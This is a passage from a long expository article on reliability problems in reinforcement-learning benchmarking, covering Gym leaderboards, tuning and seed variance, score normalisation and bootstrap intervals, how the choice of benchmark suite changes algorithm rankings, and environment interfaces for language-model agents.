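Researchers could use Gym's scoreboards to compare sample complexity as well as final performance. Users uploaded recordings from Gym's monitor, and Brockman and colleagues described the aim as peer review rather than competition. In its 2016 launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had decided against traditional leaderboards because it wanted to judge techniques by how general they are, and people can handcraft a solution to a particular task. It planned to curate a list of interesting contributions instead.

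The recordings soon became less useful for checking results. The monitor stopped recording and uploading seeds in November 2016, according to an early Gym README from OpenAI. OpenAI later replaced the scoreboards with a GitHub wiki page that anyone can edit, and volunteers began copying the old scores and write-ups to it. The monitor was removed in March 2022, according to the Farama Foundation.

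The wiki page, OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, shows how hard it is to compare scores without a common protocol:

- For the continuous version of Mountain Car, it ranks users by the number of episodes before they solved the task. The top entry is 0, for a formula that someone wrote by hand.
- For Walker2d, a score of 7,920 stands above one of 7,197, but the higher score comes from episodes with a limit of 2,000 steps instead of the usual 1,000.
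- For CarRacing, one user reported 901 points, just above the threshold of 900 for solving the task. The score included extra points that the user had added to the reward for training. Other people tested the published model and got 820.

The CarRacing correction was possible because the user had shared the code and the model, which is how Brockman and colleagues hoped the scoreboards would work. But most thresholds apply to the average score over 100 consecutive episodes, and a single training run can meet them. An entry may therefore show that one policy is good without showing that the algorithm would produce another good policy with a different seed.

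Later leaderboards have had similar problems. In the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, domimagi asked about a score that someone seemed to have edited by hand on a course leaderboard. The maintainers replied that they don't test the models themselves, and that some users edit their scores to cheat while others do so to record a better result. Agentick, a newer benchmark, specifies 25 official evaluation seeds for each task and difficulty level so that all agents get the same test episodes, but submitters still run the evaluation themselves.

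### Tuning and the choice of code

*Hyperparameters* are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. The interface doesn't set them, but they can affect a score more than the choice of algorithm. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah with two network sizes and left everything else unchanged. The average return was 2,201 with two layers of 64 units and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The larger network probably needed different values for the other hyperparameters, so a researcher who changes only the network could make PPO seem much worse than it is.

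They also compared three implementations of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, using the same hyperparameters. The table shows average returns from five runs of two million steps each:

| TRPO code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

The Baselines version of TRPO was the best of the three on Hopper and the worst on HalfCheetah. A new algorithm with a return of 1,000 on HalfCheetah would have beaten TRPO in two of the three codebases and clearly lost to it in the other. All three used the same Gym environments, so a shared interface didn't prevent these differences.

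The largest recent study of tuning, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), used offline learning to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. With hyperparameters based on the original papers, the algorithm BCQ ranked above IQL across 49 datasets, but thorough tuning reversed their order. Hyperparameters caused more variation than seeds in 92% of combinations of algorithm and dataset, though the two were about equal among the best quarter of configurations. Seeds may well matter more in online learning, where they also affect the data an agent collects.

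Most of the improvement in continuous-control scores came within the first 25 to 50 configurations, but the ranking of the algorithms took more configurations to stabilize. Omi and colleagues suggest trying 25 to 50 as a practical compromise. If a researcher tries 50 configurations of a new algorithm and only one of the old algorithm, the difference in their scores reflects the extra tuning as well as the algorithms themselves.

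Machado and colleagues recommend choosing hyperparameters on a few training games and testing on the rest, so that researchers don't tune an algorithm to the tasks that produce its score. Researchers who have only one task can at least use separate seeds for tuning and for the final runs, as *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did.

### Ten identical runs

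Two training runs with the same code and settings can end with very different scores. The seed passed to `reset` controls only the environment's random choices. The algorithm also uses random numbers for the network's initial weights and for exploration, and a GPU can produce slightly different results from the same seed.

Henderson and colleagues demonstrated this with ten runs of TRPO on HalfCheetah that differed only in their seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which researchers would normally treat as strong evidence of a real difference. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits produce larger gaps than others, so the experiment shows that five runs per algorithm can be badly misleading but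 not how often this happens.

Making everyone use the same five seeds wouldn't solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues note that it would make a result easier to repeat without showing whether the algorithm works as well with other seeds, and that the chosen seeds might favor some algorithms. Extra test episodes don't help much either, because testing one trained policy for 1,000 episodes gives a precise score for that policy but still counts as one run of the algorithm.

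### Putting different tasks on one scale

A point in Pong is not worth the same as a point in Asterix, so researchers usually normalise scores before they average them:

normalised score = (score − random) / (reference − random)

If a random agent earns 200 points and a person earns 1,200, an agent with 700 points gets a normalized score of 0.5. The interface makes it easy to measure the random agent's score but doesn't provide the reference score, which in this example is the person's 1,200. Researchers have used the scores of human players, of the policy used to record a dataset and of other algorithms as references, as well as the highest possible score.

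The choice of reference algorithm can reverse a ranking. Suppose A scores 20 and 10 on two tasks, B scores 10 and 20, and the random score is 0 on both. If A is the reference, A's average is 1 and B's is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, so B ranks higher. If B is the reference, the averages swap and A ranks higher. To avoid this, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, normalise by every algorithm in the comparison and combine the results.

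Normalised scores can also be very uneven across games. According to Agarwal and colleagues, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. In an average over 55 games, a single score of 50 adds 0.91 to the mean, almost as much as reaching human level on every game.

### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Researchers often used the median to avoid this problem, but the median hardly depends on most of the scores. An algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, or IQM, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest.

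Here are two invented algorithms with two runs on each of four games:

| Game | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.9, 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.2 |
| 4 | 6.0, 9.0 | 1.3, 1.5 |

A's mean score of 2.30 is more than twice B's 1.05, but B has the higher IQM. A's IQM is the average of the scores left after removing its two lowest (0.2 and 0.4) and two highest (6.0 and 9.0). Those scores are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, so A's IQM is 0.70, while B's is 1.05. B is better on three of the four games, and A's higher mean comes entirely from the fourth.

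The next step is to estimate how much these numbers depend on luck. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the experiment, would include the true value about 95% of the time. The *stratified bootstrap* estimates such an interval from the existing runs:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there were originally, with replacement. For A's second game, the draw could be (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.7) or (0.7, 0.7).
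2. Compute the IQM of the new set of scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.30 (1.90 to 2.70) | 1.05 (0.98 to 1.13) |
| IQM | 0.70 (0.65 to 0.75) | 1.05 (0.95 to 1.15) |

Two runs per game keep the arithmetic short but are too few for a real comparison, because the bootstrap can only resample existing runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that on Atari 100k the intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game and too narrow with three.

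The researchers trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Published medians were often far from the value expected over many repetitions. When the researchers artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25%, detecting the improvement reliably with the median took about 25 runs per game. Detecting a 10% increase took about 100. Far fewer runs were needed with the interquartile mean (IQM).

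They also calculated how likely one algorithm is to beat another on a randomly chosen task. In the example above, B has a 75% probability of beating A. On Procgen, a suite of 16 games, several published improvements had only a 50–70% probability of beating the algorithm they were compared with. In one case the probability was 40–50%, which means the supposedly better algorithm was no more likely to win than to lose.

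The IQM can hide unreliability, because if an algorithm fails completely in a fifth of its runs, the IQM discards all of those failures. Jordan and colleagues use the mean partly for this reason. Agarwal and colleagues recommend also reporting the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as 1.0. The gap is about 0.33 for A and 0.09 for B. They also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score, so that readers can see the failures.

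Henderson and colleagues recommend significance tests to check whether a higher average reflects better performance, but Agarwal and colleagues advise against them, because a yes-or-no result hides the size of the difference and people often misread "not significant" as "no difference". A confidence interval for the difference seems more useful here, since it shows both the size of the difference and the uncertainty.

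### What a reliable ranking costs

Jordan and colleagues tested whether bootstrap intervals can support a full ranking. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments, which gave them scores accurate enough to serve as a reference. They then drew 1,000 smaller datasets at each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm-environment pair, and checked how often the intervals failed to contain the reference scores.

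When all environments had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only with about 100 seeds per pair. (The paper's text gives this number, but a figure caption gives 50.) This is more than the ten runs of Agarwal and colleagues, partly because Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. If eight independent intervals are each correct 95% of the time, all of them are correct only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Jordan and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for this, but with few seeds the intervals still failed too often.

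A comparison of this size needs 8 × 14 × 100 = 11,200 training runs. With five seeds, a common number in published work, it needs 560. If each run takes an hour on one machine, the larger comparison takes 467 days and the smaller one 23. Tuning by trying 50 configurations for every pair would add another 5,600 runs, even with one seed each. Jordan and colleagues avoided these extra runs by using versions of the algorithms that leave no hyperparameters for the user to set.

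Reliable intervals can still be too wide to show which algorithm is better. With 100 seeds, the average width was about 0.15 on a scale where most scores fall between 0 and 1. Jordan and colleagues also tested weights chosen so that no algorithm could rank first merely because the weights favoured it. With those weights, identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm was better on every environment. Large differences are much easier to detect, so showing only that A is far better than B may take few runs.

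### Controlled tests or better benchmarks

Jordan and colleagues conclude that benchmarking cannot be the main evidence for an algorithm. Even a perfect ranking doesn't explain why the top algorithm performed best. They recommend controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 131 included benchmarks and 51 included such tests.

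In one of their own tests, the researchers compared ways to explore a small grid of four rooms. A goal 10 steps from the start was worth 5 points, and another 17 steps away was worth 10. One method gave the agent a bonus for rarely tried actions, while another started episodes in rarely visited states. Because the grid was small, the researchers could calculate the correct value of every state and measure how far each agent's policy fell short of it. This showed two things that a table of final returns wouldn't have. Changing the starting states improved the policy across more of the grid than the bonus did, and none of the methods came close to the best possible values, which suggested a new question about the learning rate.

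Better benchmarking matters because people still have to choose an algorithm. An engineer with a new robot wants to know whether to start with PPO or SAC, and an experiment in four rooms doesn't help much with that choice. Confidence intervals and better averages also take almost no extra work once the runs are done. Agarwal and colleagues wrote for researchers who can do only three to ten runs per task, and their methods let them report honestly how little those runs establish.

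Benchmarks and controlled experiments can be used together. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment, but would make weaker claims about how algorithms rank. Controlled experiments need repeated runs too (theirs used 100 per algorithm), but a narrow question on a small task keeps the computation manageable.

### Shared baselines

Researchers can avoid some of this work by sharing implementations. According to *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022), OpenAI Baselines was one of the earliest libraries with high-quality versions of modern algorithms. Stable Baselines is a rewrite of that library with tests, better documentation and a common set of calls for all algorithms. Its successor, Stable Baselines3, uses the PyTorch machine-learning library.

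*CleanRL* (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, 2021) puts every detail of an algorithm into a single file, so that readers can easily find the details that affect performance. The files therefore repeat code, and a correction to one algorithm may have to be copied to others. Stable Baselines3 shares code between algorithms, which makes it convenient to use but spreads each algorithm over several files. Researchers can cite a named version of either library, which is more informative than writing "we compared with PPO".

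*Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) also shares the results of nearly 25,000 training runs from a dozen libraries, including Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, with a total running time of more than eight years. Each run comes with its learning curve, hyperparameters, software versions and the exact command that started it, including the seed.

In one example, researchers tested whether a particular way of computing PPO's value targets matters. They used existing Stable Baselines3 runs as the baseline, so they had to train only the version with the changed code, which they did three times on each of 15 environments. The change made PPO worse on Atari games and had little effect on the other tasks.

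In a comparison with eight algorithms, 14 environments and 100 seeds, reusing stored results for seven of the algorithms would reduce the number of new runs from 11,200 to 1,400. The stored runs have to use the same environment version, wrappers and training budget as the new ones, which is why the recorded software versions matter. But if a popular baseline has only three stored runs and they went badly by chance, every paper that reuses them will overestimate its own improvement.

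### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Faster simulators have reduced the time needed for repeated runs. *CRAX* (2026), a GPU benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every baseline with 20 seeds on eight environments. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and more seeds narrowed it only slightly. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds because some runs never learned a useful policy.

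Running more random seeds didn't remove the effect of tuning. Changing one PPO setting, which limits how far each update can move the policy, raised the rewards of three algorithms on one task from 25–34 to about 81. They then outscored FOCOPS, which had been ahead of them.

Recommendations have become stricter. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" and recommends bootstrap intervals, with a correction when a paper makes many comparisons. But *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) says evaluation with few seeds is still common. Omi and colleagues, who had nearly a million GPU-hours, used five seeds for their final runs and used most of their compute to tune hyperparameters. Small tasks allow far more repetition, and *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* used at least 1,000 seeds.

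Training large language models is so expensive that researchers may not be able to afford even five runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from such training, accepts a single seed for some measurements if the variation within the run is small enough to limit the error. Its example is a technique for generating text faster, whose measured benefit barely changed across a range of settings. The book doesn't extend this exception to claims that one training method improves a model more than another, or that training is stable.

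## How the choice of benchmark suite shapes the ranking

Even a comparison with careful tuning and hundreds of seeds covers only the tasks that the researcher ran. Those tasks often come from the suite that ships with the interface. Gym offers the Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah tasks along with `reset` and `step`, and earlier papers have published scores on those tasks. A researcher who picks less common tasks has to run the older algorithms on them to get scores for comparison.

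### Default tasks

MBPO, which trains SAC mostly on steps generated by a learned model, is one example. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found that MBPO had about 1,000 citations by late 2024, but that only two studies had reported running it on DeepMind's Control Suite, which has similar robots to Gym's and uses the same physics engine. Computing time may be part of the explanation. With the original code, testing MBPO on six Control Suite tasks with six seeds each would have taken an estimated 104 days of GPU time. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil wrote a faster version that took about four days.

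An algorithm's code can also be specific to one suite. In Gym's Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, and the learning code has to handle this correctly. Code written for a suite without such endings may need substantial changes before it can run on Gym.

Data on how often papers use each suite are hard to find. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 papers in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*. They write in the introduction, without giving a figure, that researchers often choose environments for their popularity rather than their suitability. The survey of NeurIPS papers by Jordan and colleagues counted types of experiment, not suites.

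None of these papers isolates the effect of the interface. That would require comparing similar tasks that differ only in how easily researchers can connect to them. Atari games were already a common benchmark before Gym included them, and researchers may prefer Gym's robot tasks because it is well known what a good score looks like.

### Two robots called Hopper

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested whether algorithms that can learn to control Gym's one-legged Hopper can also learn the Control Suite's version. They trained new policies on each version, so they weren't asking whether a finished policy could move from one simulator to the other. The versions differ in three main ways:

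| | Gym | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Four parts, three controlled joints | One more part in the torso, four controlled joints |
| Reward per step | A bonus for staying upright and a bonus for forward speed, minus a small cost for effort | Between 0 and 1, and 0 after the robot topples over |
| After a fall | The episode terminates | The episode continues until step 1,000 |

Together, the last two differences make rewards rarer in the Control Suite's version.

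Voelcker and colleagues compared SAC with two model-based algorithms, MBPO and Aligned Latent Models (ALM). ALM learns a compressed description of the state and trains its policy on runs predicted by its model. They ran 30 seeds and took the hyperparameters from the original papers or standard implementations. They also tested a third version of the task, Gym's Hopper without early termination, to see how much that rule mattered.

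| Algorithm | Gym | Gym without early termination | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solved the task | About the same | Struggled |
| MBPO | Matched or beat SAC | Struggled | No reward |
| ALM | Matched or beat SAC | About the same | No reward |

The model-based algorithms would have looked better than SAC in a paper that used only Gym, and worse in one that used only the Control Suite. Moderate tuning didn't fix either model-based algorithm's failure on the Control Suite. Early termination could explain part of MBPO's failure but not ALM's, since ALM did well on Gym's Hopper without it. Voelcker and colleagues point out that another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, performs strongly on the Control Suite's version of Hopper.

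The DIAYN algorithm learns a set of skills without any reward from the environment. It gives the agent a skill number at the start of each episode, and a second network, the discriminator, predicts that number from the robot's state. The agent receives a higher reward when the number is easier to predict. In the original experiments on Gym's Hopper, the robot learned a variety of movements. When DIAYN was tested on the Control Suite's version, the robot mostly moved into a distinctive pose within 50 to 100 steps and stayed there.

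A motionless robot can satisfy DIAYN's objective, because a distinctive pose is easy to recognise. In Gym, many such poses would count as a fall and end the episode. Voelcker and colleagues therefore conclude that the skills depended on the termination rule as much as on the algorithm. This part of the study is weaker than the reward comparison, because it relies on looking at the robot's poses and compares the researchers' own implementation on one robot body with published results on another.

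The observation and action spaces of these robots don't match, so one could object that they are simply different robots. Voelcker and colleagues reply that researchers rarely care about Hopper itself but use it to stand for a wider class of problems, so an algorithm that does well on it should also do well on a similar robot with a similar goal. They contrast Hopper with ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which rankings have proved more stable. Their reply seems right if a paper claims that its algorithm is better at learning to move, but it doesn't apply to a paper that claims only a higher score on Gym's Hopper.

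### MBPO on 21 tasks

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil showed that the problem extends well beyond Hopper. They ran MBPO and SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 Control Suite tasks, with six seeds each and identical settings, so the algorithms differed only in MBPO's use of imagined data. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks, but on six of the Control Suite tasks it never improved on a random policy, although SAC did. ALM showed a similar gap between the suites, and it learned well on the Control Suite when the researchers removed its imagined data.

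They then looked for the cause:

- **Termination.** The Control Suite's tasks never end early, yet MBPO learned reasonably well on its two-legged walker.
- **Physics.** Gym's Hopper has more damping in its joints, and Gym simulates motion in smaller time steps. But the two walkers have identical damping, and the order of MBPO and SAC still differed between the suites.
- **Tuning.** The researchers tried 174 variations of MBPO's hyperparameters on two failed tasks, in 441 runs, and none worked consistently.
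- **Model errors.** MBPO's predictions were off by less than 25% on the Gym tasks and by more than 100% on the Control Suite's hopper tasks. The researchers therefore replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, after changing its `reset` to accept any stored state. With perfect predictions, MBPO began to learn where it had failed, but on four of six tasks it still didn't consistently beat SAC.

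No single difference between the suites explained the gap, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil were too pessimistic in calling it fundamental. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) describes two changes to MBPO that let it outperform SAC on every Control Suite task tested except hopper-hop and hopper-stand. The changes also repaired two later algorithms based on MBPO. Researchers had built many algorithms on MBPO since 2019, and more tests outside Gym might have exposed the weakness much earlier.

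### Changing one part of a task at a time

Gym and the Control Suite differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) instead changed one part of the task at a time. It trained TD3 on walking robots in PyBullet, another physics simulator, with ten runs for each setting.

One experiment changed the starting pose. The standard tasks begin each episode with the joints in nearly the same position. The researchers instead drew each joint's starting angle from a range

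κθ_min to κθ_max

where θ_min and θ_max are the joint's limits. With κ = 1, the robot can start in any pose its joints allow. The table gives average returns for the standard starts (κ = 0) and the widest range (κ = 1):

| Robot | Trained and tested on standard starts | Trained and tested on wide starts | Trained on standard starts, tested on wide ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,422 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
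| HalfCheetah | 2,808 | 2,002 | 2,118 |
| Walker2D | 2,459 | 585 | 10 |

A policy that performs very well on the standard Walker2D task is almost useless when the robot starts in an unfamiliar pose. The HalfCheetah policy performs much better from unfamiliar poses, perhaps because that robot is stable on the ground and soon reaches a familiar position.

The reward mattered just as much. Walker2D normally earns a bonus of 1 for every time step it stays upright. TD3 had trouble learning to walk without the bonus, and when the bonus was raised to 5, the robot learned to balance but never stepped forward. The standard bonus gave by far the best results, even though the test scores excluded it.

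The best number of simulation steps per action also varied by robot. It was one for Hopper and Walker2D, two for Ant, and three or four for Humanoid, while HalfCheetah was not particularly sensitive to this number. A suite that uses one value for all its robots therefore makes some of them harder to train than necessary.

The action space matters too. In the standard tasks, the policy sets the torque at each joint. Animators and roboticists often have the policy choose a target angle instead and let a simple controller work out the torque. Target angles often led to faster learning at first but sometimes to a lower final return. *Learning to Locomote* suggests that this is partly because the designers of these tasks chose the rewards and starting poses to suit torque control. An algorithm or action space that does badly on a standard task may therefore need a different reward, as FastTD3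 did when it was trained with a reward tuned for PPO.

These experiments used only TD3, so they show that small design choices can change a task's difficulty, but not that the same choices would change the order of two algorithms. The Hopper study is better evidence for a change in order.

### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

A common interface also makes it easier to run one algorithm on many suites without adjusting it to each, but researchers have more often adjusted their algorithms to a particular suite. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) compare the usual settings of Rainbow, developed for Atari, and TD3, developed for simulated robots. TD3's learning rate is 16 times as high as Rainbow's, and TD3 begins with 1,000 random steps, while Rainbow begins with 20,000. Someone with a new kind of task has to guess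 which settings will suit it.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tried to remove the need for such guesses. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, learns a model of the environment and improves its policy on imagined runs of about 16 steps. The main obstacle to fixed settings is that numbers vary so much in size between tasks. DreamerV3 compresses numerical observations with the function

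symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. To predict rewards, it uses a scale whose values grow exponentially, so it can handle large rewards without clipping them. It also divides large returns by their typical range before it updates the policy.

Hafner and colleagues tested it on eight sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Number | DreamerV3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | Beat MuZero and Rainbow |
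| Atari 100k, 400,000 frames | 26 | Beat every method compared except EfficientZero |
| ProcGen, games with randomised levels | 16 | Beat PPG and Rainbow |
| DMLab, three-dimensional worlds | 30 | Beat two algorithms that had ten times as much data |
| Control Suite, with joint readings | 20 | Matched TD-MPC2 |
| Control Suite, with images | 20 | Beat TD-MPC2 |
| BSuite, small diagnostic tasks | 23 | Beat Boot DQN and other methods |
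| *Minecraft* | 1 | Found diamonds in all ten training runs |

DreamerV3 also beat PPO on every set, although Hafner and colleagues had tuned PPO to do well on all of them with one configuration. In *Minecraft*, a player must obtain a sequence of 12 items to reach a diamond, and earlier systems had needed human demonstrations or a specially designed series of easier tasks. Hafner and colleagues made the game somewhat easier by making blocks break faster and giving the agent ready-made crafting actions.

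DreamerV3's results are impressive, but they cover fewer distinct tasks than the table suggests. Both Control Suite rows use the same 20 tasks, and the 26 games of Atari 100k are also among the 57 games of the full Atari benchmark. Counting each game or robot task once leaves 147. Most results come from five random seeds. The researchers used one configuration except for how often DreamerV3 trains on each stored step, which they chose to fit each benchmark's data budget. Many of the competing scores came from earlier papers, and the competing algorithms on DMLab had not been designed to learn from little data.

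### DreamerV3 on Gym

Hafner and colleagues didn't include Gym's robot tasks, but Fujimoto and colleagues did when they compared DreamerV3 with their own algorithm, MR.Q. MR.Q learns to predict the next state and reward only so that its networks have a useful description of the situation, and it never trains on imagined runs. Fujimoto and colleagues used ten seeds for each of 118 environments: 57 Atari games, 28 Control Suite tasks with joint readings, the same 28 with images, and five Gym tasks.

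DreamerV3 was the best algorithm on Atari. On Gym it scored below TD3, an algorithm from 2018, and it failed to learn the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks. Hafner and colleagues had used 20 Control Suite tasks, so at least eight of the 28 in this comparison were not among them. DreamerV3's success on more than 150 tasks therefore didn't guarantee success on other robots in the same physics engine.

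MR.Q was the best on both Control Suite sets. It was slightly behind a specialised algorithm on Gym, and behind DreamerV3 on Atari, where DreamerV3 used 40 times as many parameters. Fujimoto and colleagues knew all four sets when they designed MR.Q, so the results may also overstate how good it is. Their broader finding, which doesn't depend on MR.Q, is that the best existing algorithm on Gym wasn't the best on the Control Suite, and vice versa.

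The choice of suite can also influence an algorithm's design. MR.Q normally learns to predict several steps ahead. Reducing this to one step raised its score by 0.07 on Gym (where 1 is TD3's level) but lowered it by 0.33 on Atari (where 1 is human level). A researcher who tested only on Gym would have kept the simpler version without seeing the drop on Atari.

### A learning rule discovered on Atari

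DiscoRL makes the influence of the suite explicit, because a computer designs the learning rule from experience on benchmark tasks (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). Many agents train at once, each in its own environment, and all share a neural network that determines how they update their policies and predictions. This network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. The system then measures how well they perform and changes the shared network in ways that would have made them learn better. After many repetitions, the network is a learning rule that can train new agents.

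The researchers produced two such rules. They discovered Disco57 on the 57 Atari games and tested it unchanged on ProcGen and DMLab. They discovered Disco103 on all three suites, 103 environments in total. They then tested both rules on Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which they had used to discover either rule. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that the discovered rules improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

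With DiscoRL, researchers can list exactly which environments shaped the rule and test it on others. This is harder with algorithms designed by hand, because researchers have known the Atari games for years and their knowledge of what works there influences every new algorithm. But people chose which environments to hold back, and all six suites consist of games or game-like worlds. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a rule discovered on Atari would train a walking robot well.

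### Does breadth make a benchmark representative?

Testing on many suites partly answers Voelcker and colleagues' objection. An algorithm that depends on one suite's termination rule or reward scale will probably fail on at least one of eight suites, as MBPO did on its second. DiscoRL's results on unseen games also suggest that variety helps produce methods that work more widely.

But researchers use the suites that exist, not a random sample of the problems they care about, and a confidence interval over seeds doesn't account for this choice. Tasks within a suite also tend to share their reward design, their rules for ending episodes and often their physics engine, so 150 of them provide much less independent evidence than 150 unrelated tasks would. Averaging over tasks can also hide a failure. If Fujimoto and colleagues had given all 118 environments equal weight, the five Gym tasks would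 have made up 4% of the score. They reported each set separately, so DreamerV3's weak result on Gym is visible.

Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers should study what benchmarks represent, using measurable properties such as the *effective horizon*, which reflects how hard a game is to explore. They also want researchers to explain in their papers why they chose their environments and how features such as early termination affect the algorithm.

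The classification by Luo and colleagues is a step towards a common vocabulary. It separates an environment's dynamics (its states, actions and transitions) from the task (the reward, the starting states, the discount and the end of the episode). Hopper's extra joint therefore changes the dynamics, while its reward and termination rule change the task. Luo and colleagues also sort environments by seven features, such as the number of agents and the type of action. But both Hoppers are robots controlled by a single agent with continuous actions, so they would share most of these labels. A useful classification would have to predict where a ranking is likely to change, and the Hopper results could be used to test those predictions.

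The question is easier for an engineer with a particular robot, who can build a simulator of that robot and check it against the real one. An algorithm meant for general use needs a longer record of success across different tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues note that PPO has succeeded in team video games, drone racing and the training of language models, and that no single study could test a new algorithm so widely.

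## How the interface was rebuilt for language-model agents

When the agent is a large language model, its observation might be a question, a web page or an error message. Its action is also text, often a *tool call*, which asks the surrounding software to run a command or a search. The old interface calls can handle both. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of language-model environments that keeps `reset`, `step` and all five of Gymnasium's return values. Developers mostly had to rebuild the software around these calls, because a step can take minutes, the agent's code needs an isolated place to run, and another model may compute the reward.

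### What counts as one action

In CartPole, each push of the cart is one action, but with a language model the programmer has to choose what counts as one action. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in three responses of 500 tokens each, and runs code after each of the first two.

| One action is | Actions in the episode | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1,500 | It is hard to say what each token is worth, so successful projects have mostly rewarded only the outcome |
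| One response | 3 | Every response can have its own reward |
| The whole interaction | 1 | There is a single reward, and the discount factor has no effect |

Liu and colleagues treat each response as an action, partly because a discount factor γ below 1 then gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. They tested this with a game in which the agent guesses a hidden number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. Binary search, which halves the range each time, needs at most six guesses. If the reward for success is 1 and γ is 0.9, finding the number on the sixth guess is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 at the start of the game, and finding it on the tenth is worth 0.39. With γ = 0.999, these values are 0.995 and 0.991, so the agent has little reason to hurry. The agent trained with γ = 0.9 learned binary search. In an example game, the agent trained with γ = 0.999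 repeated a number and used all ten of its guesses.

Researchers who treat the whole interaction as one action have encouraged short solutions by tuning the maximum number of turns. This changes the environment to make up for a limitation of the algorithm, so two papers on nominally the same task may well use different turn limits.

Researchers must also choose what the model observes. GEM has wrappers that show the model only the latest output, all earlier outputs, all outputs together with its own responses, or a summary. These play much the same role as frame stacking in Atari. The wording of a task can also affect results. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, agents in Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment from the company Turing, succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars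 in ordinary language.

### Slow steps and isolated containers

Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes a model that learns to write short JavaScript programs that paint flowers. A web browser takes 69 to 96 seconds to render each program. Each training update uses eight paintings and takes 15 to 18 minutes, 70–80% of which is rendering. One run of 110 updates produced 880 paintings in about 34 hours. By comparison, the four-legged robot in Isaac Gym took 147 million steps in under 20 minutes.

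Code written by a model can also damage files or interfere with other attempts, so each attempt usually runs in its own *container*, an isolated package with its own files and software. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 106-billion-parameter model. The programming environment used more than 4,000 containers at once. For tasks that involved fixing existing software, the company stored over 20,000 container images, each with a code repository already installed.

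When Kubernetes, a standard system for managing containers, had to control so many of them, the delay grew to 2.5 seconds per command, although the commands themselves should take milliseconds. Senghaas and colleagues built a separate route for the commands and reduced the start-up time of a new container to under ten seconds. `reset` is therefore no longer almost instant, though it still takes much less effort than having somebody put a mug back on a table.

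Attempts also vary greatly in length, and waiting for the slowest would leave expensive hardware idle. Prime Intellect's training program starts a new attempt whenever a group of attempts finishes, and it updates the model's weights while other attempts are still running. Different versions of the model may therefore write different parts of the same answer. The program discards attempts that span too many versions. That limit is an algorithm setting, but it affects which episodes the algorithm learns from, so a comparison needs to report it.

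### OpenEnv's client and server

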